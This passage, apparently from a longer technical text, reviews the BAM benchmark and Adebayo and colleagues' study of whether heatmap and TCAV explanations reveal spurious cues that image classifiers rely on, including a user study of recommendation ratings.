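Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a test called BAM in which the importance of a cue varies by degrees. They pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, onto photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene across the 100,000 pictures. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

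Removing the pasted objects confirmed that the networks had learned different things. The object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about what guessing gives, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. An explanation should therefore give the dog much more importance in the object network than in the scene network for the same picture. TCAV separated the two networks best, Grad-CAM was a close second, and Integrated Gradients did worse.

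A second set of scene networks is more like the example of the grass around a golf ball. The dog appeared in every picture of some scene classes and in none of the others. It was a strong clue if only bamboo forests had dogs, and no clue if all ten scenes had them. When only bamboo forests had dogs, the network recognised 97% of the bamboo forests with a dog and 78% of those without one. The dog was then a secondary cue, since it helped the network but usually wasn't necessary. When all ten scenes had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy by only two points.

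As the dog became less informative, Grad-CAM highlighted it less, closely tracking the drop in the dog's effect on accuracy. TCAV tracked that drop slightly better. The results of the other methods, including Integrated Gradients, changed much less.

This is evidence that Grad-CAM can show secondary cues. But the dog was compact and filled a good part of the picture. Yang and Kim also averaged the heat over the dog's known outline, so the result doesn't show that a viewer would have noticed the difference. Their networks were ResNet-50s, on which Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer avoids the averaging problem it has on VGG-16.

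Another of their tests checks whether a method gives credit to something that makes no difference to the network's output. They added a dog to a photograph of a scene and adjusted the dog's pixels until the network's logits were almost the same as before, with the dog still clearly visible. The credit for that part of the picture should have stayed about the same, but most methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave it much more for more than 80% of the pictures. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did better.

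Yang and Kim suspect that multiplying by the input is part of the cause, since it makes anything conspicuous in the picture more conspicuous in the map. Each credit in Visual-TCAV includes a similar factor, the strength of the detector's response. A strong response to grass might therefore receive credit even if the grass made no difference to the logit. BAM doesn't include Visual-TCAV, so this remains to be tested.

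BAM was designed to catch false alarms rather than missed cues. Its comparison between networks penalises some misses, since a method that ignored the dog in every network would show no contrast between them. But none of the tests includes a cue like a lawn, which contributes a little at each of many positions.

### Cues that nobody has mentioned

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the person using the explanation doesn't know the cue. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, every picture of one class contained an artificial cue, which was a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

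A network counted as faulty if adding the cue to a picture from another class made it switch to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. In a normal network, this happened less than 10% of the time. The tests covered four heatmap methods, including Integrated Gradients but not Grad-CAM, and compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images.

When a picture contained the tag, the faulty networks' maps highlighted it. For dogs, their Integrated Gradients maps had a similarity of 0.79 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, but the maps from normal networks, which did not use the tag, scored 0.77. The difference was clearer on the hand X-rays, at 0.67 for the faulty networks and 0.46 for the normal ones. Even if a heatmap had coloured the grass around the golf ball, the colouring alone would not have proved that VGG-16 used the grass.

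Adebayo and colleagues imitated a user who doesn't know about the tag by comparing maps from faulty and normal networks on pictures without it. They conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault. Their numbers support this less clearly. The Integrated Gradients maps did differ, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, which they describe elsewhere as weak. But a user normally has no second network to compare with, and a map of a picture without the tag can't point to the tag.

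TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts. When they tested only the anatomical concepts for the hand X-rays, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between the faulty and normal networks. With so few concepts, they could have missed a real difference, but the result fits the earlier point that scoring only dimples and roundness would not reveal the grass. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps did.

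Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or the training pictures that had influenced the prediction most. The researchers told half the groups that the network might rely on spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

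| | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV each lowered the median rating of the faulty network by one point compared with the normal one. That may reflect some suspicion, but a rating of 3 is neutral and wouldn't keep the network from being used. The warning also made people with TCAV scores less willing to recommend the normal network.

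Of the three artificial cues, the blurred background is the most like the grass, because it lies outside the object and covers a large area. The faulty networks depended heavily on the blur, but all four heatmap methods had trouble showing this. TCAV also had trouble detecting it, even when the researchers tested blur as a concept. Grass might be easier for TCAV because it has a visible texture and colour, but it is spread across the background like the blur, which is a disadvantage for a heatmap.
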